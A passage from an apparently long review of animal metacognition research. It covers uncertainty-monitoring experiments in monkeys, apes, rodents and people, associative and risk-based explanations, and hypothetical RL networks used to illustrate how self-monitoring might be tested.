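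One of the two monkeys still declined selectively near the boundary, and it continued to do so with new ranges of density, where it had received immediate feedback only on the easiest pictures. It also declined equally often at two densities, although it was right on 95% of the trials it attempted at one and only 24% at the other. An animal that relied on its history of rewards should have declined far more often at the second density.

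This result is good evidence that the monkey was not tracking rewards for each density, but it does not show accurate self-monitoring either. The monkey scored 24% on a two-way choice, far below chance, so it was usually putting those pictures in the wrong category. Its boundary between sparse and dense seems to have differed from the experimenters'. It apparently declined where it was torn between the two answers, and did not notice that it was confidently wrong elsewhere. Response competition would produce the same pattern, because the option to decline was on the screen with the other two responses.

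Couchman and colleagues (2010) reported a similar experiment in which the monkeys saw the most difficult pictures only when feedback was delayed. They argued that the monkeys' success ruled out low-level associative learning. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, disagreed and showed that a simple reinforcement learning model reproduces their main findings. The model updates a record of the reward each response to each stimulus has brought, much as the invented agent does.

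An agent can learn from rewards that arrive late and out of order, as a small calculation shows. Suppose it works in blocks of ten trials and credits every response in a block with the block's total reward. For any one trial, the other nine contribute the same amount on average whether the agent answers or declines. So the difference in average credit between answering and declining is still 4p − 3, and the agent still ends up declining when p is below 0.75. The other trials add random variation, so it needs roughly ten times as much experience. This is one simple way for reward learning to cope with delayed feedback, but monkeys may do it differently.

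Monkeys can learn when rewards are delayed by one trial. In *Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) learn two-choice discriminations under displaced reinforcement*, Church, Jackson and Smith (2020) gave four macaques the feedback for each trial only after they had responded to the next one, and the monkeys learned a series of tasks. Learning from a scrambled summary of a whole block is much harder than learning from feedback delayed by one trial. Still, delayed feedback only makes reward learning a less likely explanation for declining and does not rule it out.

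For RL agents, delaying the reward does almost nothing to rule out reward learning as the explanation for declining. The Generals.io agent's only reward came hundreds of moves after some of the decisions that determined the result, but it still learned to play well because it played a very large number of games.

### Transfer to new tasks

An animal that has learned only that certain stimuli lead to bad outcomes should have to relearn when to decline if the stimuli change. Subias and colleagues list experiments, including those by Templer and Hampton and by Brown and colleagues, on whether macaques transfer their use of the decline response to new pictures or tasks. They report general agreement that simple associative learning cannot fully explain the results from primates, in large part because of this transfer.

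How much a transfer test shows depends on what the old and new tasks have in common. Jozefowiez and colleagues argue that their model can handle a new task as long as it uses the same kind of stimulus. A monkey that has learned what each density is worth can compare that value with the value of declining, even if the experimenter has moved the boundary. The researchers concede that the model may fail when the tasks are very different. For example, monkeys that had learned to bet on their perceptual judgements went on to bet sensibly in a memory test, and it is hard to see how a shape on a screen could resemble a memory.

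Hampton points out that the monkeys took longer over wrong answers in both tasks. A monkey that had learned to bet less after a slow answer could have applied the same rule in the memory test. Transfer therefore rules out the cues that the experimenter changed, but the monkeys could still have relied on cues common to both tasks, such as response time.

Even if the model failed every transfer test, Jozefowiez and colleagues would not accept this as evidence for metacognition. The failure would count only against their model, and someone might devise a better one without metacognition. They compare inferring metacognition from such a failure to treating a gap in evolutionary theory as proof of intelligent design. They argue that the case for metacognition has to come from a model that includes it and explains the data better than models without it, and they wrote that no such model existed.

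### Two models of one macaque

Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, built a simple model of that kind and compared it with an associative one. Their data came from a macaque named Murph, who completed about 3,000 trials of the dot task with 60 levels of density. At each level they recorded how often he responded "sparse", responded "dense" or declined, which gave 180 proportions to explain.

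In the associative model, the pull towards "sparse" or "dense" weakens as pictures approach the boundary, because errors there have made those responses unattractive. The pull towards declining is the same for every picture, and the monkey makes whichever response has the strongest pull. The model's two adjustable numbers set how fast the pull of those two responses weakens and how strong the pull towards declining is.

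In the metacognitive model, the monkey monitors its uncertainty and places two limits on the scale of density. It answers when its impression falls outside the limits and declines when it falls between them. The model again has two adjustable numbers, which are the positions of the limits. Their best values were 27.1 and 34.2, on either side of the true boundary at 30.5. Both models include the same perceptual noise.

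The associative model's predictions differed from the observed proportions by .019 on average, and the metacognitive model's by .014. Smith and colleagues do not conclude that the metacognitive model is better, because they found the two interchangeable. When they fitted the metacognitive model to the associative model's predictions instead of to Murph's responses, the average difference was only .0013. They also simulated 17 animals with gaps of different widths between the limits and fitted the associative model to each. As the gap widened, the strength of the pull towards declining rose along a smooth curve, so the width of the gap could be calculated from the strength of the pull, and vice versa.

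The worked example shows why this happens. The value of answering, 4Φ(|x|/σ) − 3, rises steadily as the reading moves away from the boundary, and it equals the value of declining at −0.67σ and +0.67σ. We can say that the agent declines when answering is worth less than declining, or that it declines when the reading falls between those two points. Both descriptions pick out the same trials, so the labels "pull" and "uncertainty" don't affect the predictions.

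Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers make an elementary mistake when they take the fit of an associative model as proof of associative learning. A person will carry an umbrella if it is raining, but someone carrying an umbrella may just be avoiding the sun. Smith and colleagues apply the same standard to their own position, so the fit of the metacognitive model is no evidence of metacognition either.

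They don't reject modelling altogether. One theory of how monkeys learn categories is that an animal stores every example it has seen and compares new items with all of them. A perfectly typical item can't be close to every stored example, so the theory predicts that animals will sometimes reject it. In an earlier experiment, a macaque accepted such items more often than predicted, and the theory's predictions were off by about 10% for each type of item. That model could fail because it included a specific claim about how memory is organised, and the two models of Murph include no comparable claim.

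The equivalence is also limited to response proportions in one task with fixed payoffs and a steady level of noise. If the penalty for errors changed, an animal that averages its rewards would behave differently from one that estimates its chances, until the first had relearned its averages. The theories behind the models can therefore make different predictions, even though the two curves can't be used to tell them apart.

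A 2013 experiment on Murph's task provides evidence beyond the curves. Smith's group gave macaques a second task at the same time, which occupied their working memory and attention. The monkeys' sparse and dense responses held up fairly well, but their declining was severely disrupted. An associative model that treats all three as the same kind of response can't explain this difference. The finding suggests that declining requires more deliberate control than sorting does. It doesn't show that the monkeys represent their own uncertainty, and an animal could have learned from rewards to use its working memory in this way.

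### Morgan's canon

When two models fit equally well, many psychologists prefer the associative one on principle. Morgan's canon, named after the early comparative psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, is the rule that an animal's behaviour should be explained by the lowest psychological process that could produce it. Jozefowiez and colleagues argue that a related principle, Occam's razor, almost compels the conclusion that animals lack metacognition.

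Smith and colleagues doubt that the associative explanation is the simpler one. Critics have variously proposed that animals decline trials because they avoid unpleasant stimuli, remember past rewards, respond to their own slowness or notice their own hesitation. Each proposal may be simple, but an animal that relied on a different cue in every task would need a complicated way of switching between cues. A single uncertainty signal could work across tests of perception, memory and number.

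They also appeal to common ancestry, since monkeys and people have similar brains and produce nearly identical results on some of these tasks. Jozefowiez and colleagues argue conversely that if a model without metacognition explains the monkeys' results, it may explain the people's too. They note that people's feelings of knowing depend on the cues that ordinary associative learning would predict. The similarity is therefore a reason to explain both species in the same way, but it does not favour either explanation.

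According to Beran's *Animal Metacognition* (2019), the dispute over associative learning had mostly subsided by then. Crystal remained cautious, but most of the other researchers in it had moved on to asking whether a flexible, deliberate decision to decline has to involve metacognition or could rest on an estimate of risk.

### What reward learning explains in an RL agent

Researchers know that reward learning produced an RL agent's behaviour, because they wrote the training algorithm and it adjusts the network according to reward. If the agent learns to decline hard trials, an associative account of its training is therefore true. That account explains how the agent came to decline, but not what it has learned to respond to.

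Two hypothetical networks illustrate the difference. A researcher trains both to sort pictures of dots by density, using the same algorithm and pictures, the payoffs from the worked example, and noise σ equal to 1. The first network learns to decline whenever its reading is within 0.67 of the boundary. The second has many units that each estimate the density, and it learns to decline when these estimates vary too much, given how far their average is from the boundary. On the training pictures, the two networks make the same choices and earn the same rewards.

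The researcher now doubles the noise, which lowers the accuracy of a reading of 1 from 84% to 69%. The first network still answers, and loses an average of 0.23 per answer. The units in the second network disagree more than before, so that network declines. Reward learning produced both rules, but only the second network uses a measure of its own reliability, so only it is metacognitive under the definition Shea and colleagues proposed.

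If the noise makes the pictures visibly dimmer, a network could learn that dim pictures bring little reward, which is an environmental cue association. A better method is to leave the pictures alone and add the noise to the network's internal activity, much as experimenters used magnetic stimulation to disrupt a macaque's memory. The screen would then look the same with or without the noise.

Training conditions affect which kind of network is likely to result. If the noise is always the same, the second network's measure of disagreement earns it no extra reward. If the noise varies from trial to trial, a network that ignores it loses reward on the noisier trials, so training favours one that takes it into account. Rewards can therefore favour self-monitoring as well as substitute for it.

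Morgan's canon gives little guidance here because it is unclear which of the two networks uses the lower process. Across many tasks, a shared signal of unreliability might take up less of a network than a separate rule for each task. Researchers also have less need for a tie-breaking principle, because they can look inside the network and disable the units that carry the signal.

A researcher can also stop a network from learning during a transfer test by freezing its connections beforehand. A monkey keeps learning during the test, so only its first few trials are free of new training, whereas thousands of trials with a frozen network are as informative as the first. If the network is recurrent, its internal state could still carry information about recent rewards and change its choices, so the researcher also has to reset that state between trials or withhold rewards during the test.

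## Bets, searches and predictions of one's own performance

When an animal declines a trial, it gives no answer to score, and the option to decline often competes with the answers on the screen. Other tests avoid one or both problems by having animals bet on an answer they have already given, look for missing information, reconsider a choice, or pick the task at which they expect to do best.

### Betting on an answer already given

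The best-known betting experiment comes from *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace, 2006). *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes the memory version, in which a rhesus macaque saw six pictures and then a set of nine that included one of the six. The monkey touched the picture it took to be familiar and then chose between two icons. One icon won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong. The other always won one token. The monkeys could exchange tokens for food.

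If p is the chance that the answer was right, the risky bet earns an average of 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 tokens. This is more than the one certain token only when p is above two thirds. A monkey that picked one of the nine pictures at random would lose about 2.3 tokens per risky bet on average, so it had a much stronger reason to be careful than an animal guessing between two answers. The monkeys made the risky bet more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

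Response competition doesn't explain this result. The monkey has already touched a picture by the time the icons appear, even if that picture attracted it only weakly, and it can't escape the test by choosing either icon.

The monkeys also transferred their betting to new tasks immediately, though Hampton thinks they could have done so by relying on how slowly they responded. A later experiment provides some evidence against this explanation. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports on four macaques that staked time instead of tokens. Their ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was above zero for both memory and perception. According to Subias and colleagues, these monkeys did not rely on their response times unless the experimenters disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex.

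The monkeys don't always base their bets on the memory itself. Subias and colleagues describe an experiment in which macaques' confidence varied with the contrast of the pictures, although contrast didn't affect their accuracy. The finding shows that a bet can depend on a cue that an onlooker could also see. It doesn't show that monkeys lack metacognition, because people make similar mistakes.

In a simpler kind of bet, chimpanzees took a memory test on a computer and had to walk to a food dispenser before learning whether they were right. A chimpanzee that arrived late lost the reward. The chimpanzees set off more often after right answers. Carruthers and Williams reply that this takes only a judgement about the picture the chimpanzee just touched, that it had been on the screen before. The same reply could apply to the macaques' tokens, but only if the judgement comes in degrees. A macaque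 touches a picture on every trial but makes the risky bet on only some of them, so something has to separate its firmer judgements from its weaker ones.

*Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* describes giving people a version of the monkeys' betting task. The paper notes that this task measures how well a strategic response, the bet, matches the accuracy of the answer, whereas the usual human test measures people's judgements about their own answers. If people can bet well without making such judgements, monkeys might too.

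In Kornell and colleagues' second experiment, monkeys learned to ask for hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. Pigeons have done something similar, though less convincingly. In one experiment, two of four pigeons asked for hints more often while a sequence was new to them, but they did not carry the habit over to a different task.

### Looking before choosing

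Looking, like asking for a hint, changes what the animal knows. In the tubes test, which Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter introduced in 2001, an experimenter puts food in one of several tubes and lets an ape choose one. On some trials the ape watches the food go in, and on others a barrier blocks its view. It can always bend down and look through the tubes before choosing. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas look more often when they have not seen where the food went. The test needs little training, so the apes have less opportunity to learn by association when to look.

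An ape could pass the test by following the rule "search until you see food, then take it". An ape that watched the food go in has already seen it and has no need to search. Several results are hard to explain this way. When Call shook the tube so that the food rattled, apes that could use the sound looked less often, although they still hadn't seen any food. In another experiment, chimpanzees and orangutans needed to find a tool rather than food, and they peeked over a barrier more often if they hadn't seen the tools beforehand. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Monkeys Know When They Don't Know Something?* reports that free-ranging monkeys rarely went to the centre of a tube when looking there would tell them nothing. One result does favour the rule. Apes that have found every tube but one empty could infer where the food is, but they seldom choose the last tube without checking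 it.

Response competition is another possible explanation. Seeing the food go in may create a strong urge to reach for that tube, and apes may look simply when they have no such urge. If so, better food should strengthen the urge and reduce looking. But Call found that apes looked more often when the food was better, even when they had seen where it was. Subias and colleagues warn that apes may simply enjoy looking at good food. When Call made looking more tiring, the apes cut down on unnecessary looks but still looked when they needed to. The evidence from monkeys is weaker. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* reports that some animals responded to how much effort looking took and others to the quality of the food, but only one responded to both.

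Carruthers and Williams accept that these searches are flexible but attribute them to curiosity, which they consider an emotion like fear. Just as fear prepares an animal to run and can also lead it to plan an escape, curiosity prepares an animal to approach and look, and it lasts until the animal acquires a belief that answers its question. A failure to recognise or remember something can trigger curiosity, but the question is about the world. They point out that pigeons will give up part of a reward to learn a few seconds early whether food is coming. Ten-month-old infants who have watched an object apparently pass through a wall will bang it on a surface, as if to test whether it is solid. Carruthers and Williams see no need to credit such infants with thoughts about what they know.

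Most of the evidence against the "find the food" rule does not count against this account. An animal curious about where the food is can find out from a rattle as well as from a glimpse, and it can be just as curious about a tool. Higher stakes could strengthen curiosity, and effort could outweigh it. The extra looks at food whose location the apes had already seen are harder to explain, because their curiosity already had an answer. Unless they looked because they enjoyed it, something must have made them treat that answer as less than certain.

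### Whether a search is aimed at the missing fact

An animal that knows what information it lacks should look where it can find it. Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, tested this with cups that had an upper and a lower compartment. One of three cups held food in both compartments, and the others held food in only one. The monkeys could stand to look into the upper compartments or crouch to look up through a transparent shelf into the lower ones. The experimenters filled some compartments in full view and others behind a screen, so a monkey might need to check only the upper compartments or only the lower ones.

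The nine monkeys looked more often when the cups were opaque than when they were transparent, but the direction they looked did not match the missing information. Some had started looking before the cups were full, so in a second experiment the researchers kept the table out of viewing range until then, with the same result. In a third experiment, 16 monkeys chose among four cups, only one of which both held food and had no lid. Looking from above showed which cups had lids, and looking from below showed which held food. The monkeys again looked more often when they could not see the cups, but not in the direction that would have helped.

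| Experiment | Chance | Correct, contents in view | Correct, contents hidden | Hidden, after looks that gave the missing facts | Hidden, after other looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 61% | 50% | 58% | 48% |
| 2 | 33% | not tested | 47% | 52% | 46% |
| 3 | 25% | 68% | 36% | 38% | 34% |

The useful looks did not improve the monkeys' choices significantly in any of the experiments.

Jordan and colleagues argue that the third experiment counts against the "find the food" rule, because the monkeys often looked from above, where they could see lids but not food. They conclude that capuchins can notice that they lack information without knowing which information they lack. However, the data would also fit a still simpler rule of looking around when something blocks the view. Every monkey completed its sessions with visible contents before its session with hidden contents, so the extra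 looking might have been a reaction to the obstruction.

A well-aimed search would not have settled the dispute with Carruthers and Williams either, because a monkey that was curious about what was in the top of a cup would look there without having to represent its own ignorance. The capuchins' failure suggests that their curiosity was not that specific. Rhesus macaques have shown finer control in a task where they had to classify a picture hidden behind several blocks. They pressed a button that removed one block at a time, and pressed it more often when the blocks hid more of the picture. If one block hid the whole picture, they kept pressing until that block was gone.

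### Rats and mice

A search can easily look like metacognition, as results from mice show. In *Information-seeking in mice (Mus musculus) during visual discrimination*, Hataji and Goto (2024) trained six mice to touch the brighter of two squares on a screen. A mouse could first touch a patterned square, which removed the darker square and left only the right answer. The mice used the patterned square more often when the other two were similar in brightness, as they would if they were using metacognition.

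Hataji and Goto then added two new kinds of trial. In one, only the correct square was present, so the mice didn't need help. In the other, both squares were equally bright, and without help the mice were right only 52% of the time. The mice asked for help most often in the first kind of trial and least often in the second. They seem to have been responding to how dark the screen was, since it was darker with one square than with two. In another test with four equally difficult pairs, they almost never asked for help with the brightest pair. When the mice had to compare the tilt of two lines instead, they again asked most often when only the correct line was present. Without these extra trials, the mice would have appeared to be monitoring their uncertainty.

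The best evidence from rats is more encouraging, but it has gaps. In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* (Yuki, Sakurai and Yanagihara, 2023), six rats poked their noses into a lit hole for eight seconds. A dim light then came on for two seconds in a hole behind them, where they could get water. Until a rat had learned the timing, it had to look back to tell whether the light was on. In a control task, the front light went out when the rear light came on, so the rat didn't need to look back.

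The rats looked back about three times as often in the main task as in the control task, mostly towards the end of the interval, and they did so less with practice. Yuki and colleagues interpret this as a search that fades once the rat knows the timing. But looking back also declined with practice in the control task, and the two declines did not differ significantly. The researchers also accept that the rats may have turned round because they increasingly expected water.

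A pilot study with four rats, *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, examined whether rats study for an upcoming test. Each rat had 30 seconds to explore two areas, each with an object marking where food was buried. Before the test, the experimenters removed the object from one area and left the other in place. The rats spent about a second less exploring the object they would have to remember, even though they found the food in that area 57% of the time after exploring the object and 22% of the time otherwise. They may have preferred the area where the object stayed because they always found the food there. Scrub-jays did better in a similar experiment, spending longer watching a compartment with four possible hiding places than one with a single hiding place.

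### Changing a choice when the evidence changes

An animal may also have to reconsider an answer when new information contradicts it. Subias and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Madagain and colleagues showed chimpanzees and children two boxes that contained rewards of different sizes. After the participants chose a box, the experimenters turned both boxes to show a second window in each. Lenses in the windows could make the smaller reward look larger. When the two views conflicted, chimpanzees and five-year-olds looked in from the top before making a final choice, but three-year-olds did not. In a second experiment, a partner disagreed with the first choice by pointing to the other box. The children tended to look again, but the chimpanzees ignored the partner.

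*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of the evidence about which box held food. Seeing food in a box was strong evidence, and hearing a rattle or seeing crumbs was weak evidence. If the strong evidence came first, the chimpanzees tended to keep their choice when weaker evidence favoured another box. If the weak evidence came first, they tended to switch. So they weren't just following the latest cue or sticking to their first choice, although a rule such as "seen food beats a rattle" would explain both results. ScienceAlert describes a further experiment with a third box, about which the chimpanzees had no evidence. When the experimenters took away the box with strong evidence, the chimpanzees mostly chose the one with weak evidence, which shows that they had kept track of the weaker evidence even while another box was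 the better choice.

In the most interesting trials, researchers undermined evidence the chimpanzees already had. According to Particle.news' *Chimps Weigh Evidence and Change Their Minds, Science Study Finds*, a chimpanzee might learn that the food it had seen was only a picture, or that a stone had caused the rattle it had heard. The chimpanzees changed their choices accordingly. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent and weigh evidence explicitly, and they call this reflective process metacognitive.

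It is true that a stone in a box is not evidence that the food is somewhere else. It matters only because it changes what the rattle shows, which makes it tempting to say that the chimpanzee must be thinking about its evidence. But an animal could respond correctly just by reasoning about what causes rattles. Suppose a box has a 50% chance of containing food, food always rattles, and one box in ten contains a stone that also rattles, whether or not there is food. After a rattle, the chance of food is

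0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

If the animal then sees a stone in the box, the chance of food falls back to 0.5, because the stone would have made the box rattle with or without food. The calculation involves food, stones and noises, but not the animal's beliefs or its reasons for them.

The same applies to the picture of food, since an animal can learn that the window contains a picture without considering its earlier belief. The results are good evidence that chimpanzees reason flexibly, but they don't show a chimpanzee asking whether its belief is justified, so even Bermúdez could accept them. To show that, an experiment would probably have to undermine the chimpanzee's own reliability and leave the facts about the boxes alone.

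### Predicting one's own success

A monkey's chance of finding fruit may depend on which tree it is in or on how well it climbs. In *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026) call the first an environment-dependent probability and the second a performance-dependent probability. An agent that learns only the average reward for each option does not need to separate them. The experiment tested whether macaques separate them.

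On each trial, a macaque chose between two displays of moving dots, a skill option and a luck option. The skill option had 100 white dots, of which between 3% and 75% moved in the same direction. If the monkey later reported that direction correctly, it always got juice, so its chance of a reward depended on how well it could see the motion. The luck option had between 10 and 90 blue dots, all moving together. Their direction was easy to see, but the chance that a correct report earned juice ranged from 10% with 10 dots to 90% with 90 dots.

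The dots in both displays moved downwards while the monkey chose between them. The chosen display then turned 90 degrees in an unpredictable direction, and the monkey had to report whether the dots were now moving left or right. Before choosing, the monkey could therefore judge how hard the task would be but could not work out the answer.

Miyamoto and colleagues analysed the choices with an equation of this form:

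ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β₁ × skill + β₂ × luck

P is the probability of choosing the skill option. *Skill* is the monkey's own average accuracy at that level of motion, and *luck* is the chance that the other option would be rewarded. A monkey that wanted the most juice would weight skill and luck equally but in opposite directions, with β₁ positive and β₂ negative.

Over 48 sessions with four macaques, β₁ was positive and β₂ negative on average, so the monkeys took both probabilities into account. One monkey's average β₁ was below zero. When the researchers looked only at displays in which at least 25% of the dots moved together, β₁ was positive for all four. They suggest that macaques can predict their success only when the task is fairly easy. This is plausible, but they ran the second analysis after noticing the negative average, so the idea needs testing on new data. On a broader measure,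 all four monkeys chose the skill option more often when it was the better choice.

The 23 people who did a similar task gave the two probabilities about equal weight. The macaques relied more on luck than on skill, and the difference between the species was statistically significant.

An animal could make all these choices by learning how often each kind of display had led to a reward. Miyamoto and colleagues therefore compared skill trials of equal difficulty. On some, the monkey had turned down a luck option with a high chance of reward, which makes sense only if it expects to do unusually well. On others, the luck option had a low chance of reward, so the monkey gave up little by turning it down. All four macaques reported the direction of motion more accurately after turning down the good luck option. Learning an average success rate for each level of motion would not produce this difference,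 which resembles the higher accuracy on chosen tests than on forced tests of the same difficulty.

Variations in alertness might still explain this result. An alert monkey could see the motion more clearly both when choosing and when answering. It might then choose the skill option because clear motion usually leads to a reward, without estimating its own ability. Miyamoto and colleagues checked whether monkeys improved more in sessions when they were generally more willing to take the skill option, and found no such relationship. That check does not rule out changes in alertness from one trial to the next.

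Brain scans of three of the macaques showed that, while the monkeys were choosing, activity in area 45a of the prefrontal cortex followed the chance of success at the skill option. Activity in a nearby area, 47/12o, followed the chance that the luck option would bring a reward. The signal in area 45a peaked earlier but not higher when the monkey went on to choose the skill option. In people, a single region further forward, the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex, seems to handle both probabilities.

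The researchers then used ultrasound to briefly disrupt each area before three of the macaques did the task, in 80 sessions including controls. In the control sessions, they used sham stimulation or targeted an area with no role in the task. After disruption of area 45a, the monkeys avoided the skill option even when it was the better choice, especially when the motion was easy to see. After disruption of area 47/12o, the luck option's chance of giving a reward had less influence on their choices. Neither disruption affected how accurately they reported the direction of the dots. When the monkeys chose between two luck options, disrupting area 47/12o made their choices worse than in the control sessions, but the effect did not differ significantly from that of disrupting area 45a.

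The results are strong evidence that macaques use different brain areas to choose a task and to perform it. They are weaker evidence that area 45a represents the monkey's own ability. Miyamoto and colleagues argue that area 45a does not simply track expected reward, because its activity did not vary with the luck option's chance of reward. They also found that its activity followed the monkeys' accuracy more closely than it followed the raw amount of motion. But the skill option always depended on motion and the luck option on the number of dots, so area 45a might have tracked the learned value of motion, and area 47/12o the learned value of number. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a different skill and a different signal for luck.

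## Whether animals represent their uncertainty or only act on it

A monkey could be unaware of being uncertain even if it declines trials, places bets and chooses tasks using a signal that tracks its own chance of being right, rather than values it has learned for particular stimuli. Subias and colleagues credit Perner with the distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. A tired driver, for example, reacts slowly and misses her exit whether or not she has noticed that she is tired. Uncertainty may likewise make an animal search or give up although nothing in the animal represents it.

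Perner (2011), in *Metacognition of Ignorance*, describes a similar gap in children who can't yet say whether they know what is in a box or are guessing. Much younger children, and many animals, look for more information when they are ignorant. Perner asks whether the children only have trouble with words such as "know" or are unaware of what they know. The searching is some evidence that the trouble is with words, but it can't settle the question, because ignorance could make a child search without her knowing that she is ignorant.

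### The risk account

Carruthers and Williams explain how an animal could decline hard trials without representing its uncertainty. Their account has five steps:

1. Before responding, the animal represents the actions open to it, such as touching "sparse", touching "dense" or declining.
2. It anticipates what each action will probably lead to. On a hard trial, it expects that neither answer will succeed and that a dull time-out without food will follow.
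3. It responds emotionally to these prospects. Both answers feel bad, while declining, which leads straight to the next trial, feels neutral or slightly good.
4. It takes the option that feels best.
5. All of this concerns actions and their outcomes, so no step requires the animal to represent its own uncertainty.

The first four steps come from research on how people make decisions without talking themselves through the options. They differ from an associative account because an animal that anticipates outcomes could adjust as soon as it learned that the penalty for errors had fallen, whereas the agent that only averages its rewards would go on declining. Carruthers and Williams accept that monkeys make flexible, deliberate decisions, so their account is compatible with the evidence that caused trouble for associative models, such as transfer to new tasks. It is also compatible with the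 finding that a second task disrupts declining, since imagining outcomes presumably takes working memory too.

Much depends on how a poor impression becomes an expectation of failure. Two pictures of the same density can leave a monkey with a good impression or a poor one. In Carruthers and Williams's account of Hampton's memory test, the monkey tries to keep an image of the picture in working memory. If it still has the image, it expects to succeed and takes the test. If the image has decayed or gone, it is more inclined to decline. They think this requires the monkey to have a memory but not to monitor it, because acting differently with a memory than without one is just part of having a memory.

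That is convincing when the monkey's mental image is either present or absent. But when the image has partly decayed, the monkey has to respond to how degraded it is, and the degradation is in the image, not in the picture the monkey saw. A process that represents this degradation and uses it to guide the decision would be metacognitive under Shea and colleagues' definition. Carruthers and Williams could reply that the degradation causes the bad feeling directly, without being represented.

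People who do the monkeys' tasks say that they declined trials because they were aware of being uncertain, and Smith's group has treated this as a clue to what monkeys do. Carruthers and Williams give these reports little weight. Someone who has to explain afterwards why she declined will correctly infer that she was uncertain, but she may not have been thinking about her uncertainty at the time, and even if she was, that thought may not have made her decline. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are poor at identifying which of their mental states caused an action.

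The risk account could also explain the capuchins' reluctance to decline. In 2012 Carruthers and a colleague suggested that capuchins are less sensitive to risk than macaques, partly because the two species forage differently. Capuchins later declined more often when they had six answers to choose from, which made a guess more likely to fail, and Carruthers and Williams count this as confirmation. But an animal that represented its own uncertainty would also have more reason to decline when a guess was more likely to fail, so the result doesn't favour either account.

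An experiment that Proust cites for the other side has the same weakness. Monkeys collected tokens on a screen by sorting pictures, and they lost every token they had if they made an error. Before answering, they could cash in their tokens, but doing so brought a time-out. They often cashed in when they were uncertain. Proust infers that they combined their uncertainty with the reward at stake, but an animal that only anticipated losing its tokens would do the same.

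Carruthers and Williams also give an evolutionary reason for doubt. People judge their own knowledge rather inaccurately, and the skill develops late, varies between cultures and seems to depend partly on instruction. If monkeys and people had inherited metacognition from a common ancestor, natural selection should have made people much better at it, because human life depends heavily on learning. This argument holds only if an inherited ability would show up in the judgements people report. A defender of procedural metacognition can reply that people use the inherited ability when they decline trials, which they do about as sensibly as macaques.

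### One ability or two

If declining depends on awareness of one's uncertainty, people who decline well should also be good at saying how sure they are. *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment that Carruthers and Williams cite against this. It compared 21 autistic and 22 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ. Carruthers, who was part of the team, believes that people know their own minds through the same ability they use to read other people's. Autistic people tend to find reading other minds harder, so he expected them to be worse at judging their own confidence too.

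Each participant saw 60 pairs of lines or patches of dots and had three seconds to pick the longer line or the patch with more dots. They won 10 pence for a right answer, lost 10 pence for a wrong one, and could click a red arrow to skip a pair at no cost. The verbal task replaced the arrow with the question "Are you confident?" after each answer. Participants won or lost the 10 pence only if they said "yes".

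The autistic adults did worse on the verbal task by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but they did no worse at skipping. Across all 43 people, the correlation between the two tasks was only 0.12 and not statistically significant. Skill at reading other minds explained about 14% of the variation in the accuracy of people's confidence but almost none of the variation in how well they skipped.

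Nicholson and colleagues conclude that people can decline strategically without representing their own uncertainty, though they do not claim that macaques are incapable of representing theirs. The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The autistic participants skipped about 6% of the pairs and the others 13%, so a typical score depended on only four to eight skipped pairs. Participants had little reason to skip, because guessing and skipping both broke even on average, and anyone with the slightest idea of the answer did better to give it. Those who never skipped scored zero for adaptive behaviour, although never skipping was a good policy. Such rough scores could easily hide a moderate relationship. Even without that problem, a correlation of 0.12 among 43 people is compatible with a true value from about −0.19 to 0.41.

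*Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, by the same team, found a similar pattern with bets. In its first experiment, 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic children and teenagers compared two patches, then clicked a triangle to bet 30 points on their answer or a circle to bet 10. The verbal version had the same payoffs but replaced the shapes with "yes" and "no" answers to the question about confidence. The correlation between the two versions was −0.001. In the second experiment, 160 students did one version or the other. Half also had to listen to recorded phrases and say what the speaker was thinking or feeling. The table shows the average ratio of meta-d′ to d′.

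| Participants | Betting with shapes | Answering "Are you confident?" |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children and teenagers | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| Non-autistic children and teenagers | 0.60 | 1.45 |
| Students with no second task | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Students also judging a speaker's state of mind | 1.08 | 0.02 |

Only the two differences in the right-hand column were statistically significant. To test whether any distraction would have had this effect, the researchers gave the verbal version to 62 more people while they also had to say whether a speaker was male or female. This second task did not significantly reduce the accuracy of their confidence.

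This comparison is better than the one with the red arrow because the two versions had the same payoffs. It suggests that answering a question about confidence uses something that betting doesn't require. But the triangle was the better choice for anyone more likely to be right than wrong, so people again had little reason to bet carefully. The ratios also varied widely between individuals, and the standard deviation was larger than the average in five of the table's eight cells. Both studies come from largely the same researchers, so an independent replication would be valuable.

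Even a true correlation of zero would not settle whether people have two separate kinds of metacognition. Carruthers and Williams concede that the data don't rule out two kinds, but they see little reason to believe in them. They add that anyone who believes in two kinds must give up the idea that the monkeys' ability is a first step towards human self-awareness.

Proust's theory predicts that acting on uncertainty can be separate from representing it. She cites a study in which three-year-olds skipped hard trials sensibly, and how well they did so was unrelated to their scores on false-belief tests. But she also thinks that people's reports of confidence draw partly on the feelings that guide them in declining trials. If so, adults' skill at declining should correlate weakly with the accuracy of their confidence reports, and the studies so far are too imprecise to tell a weak correlation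 from none.

### When confidence and knowledge come apart

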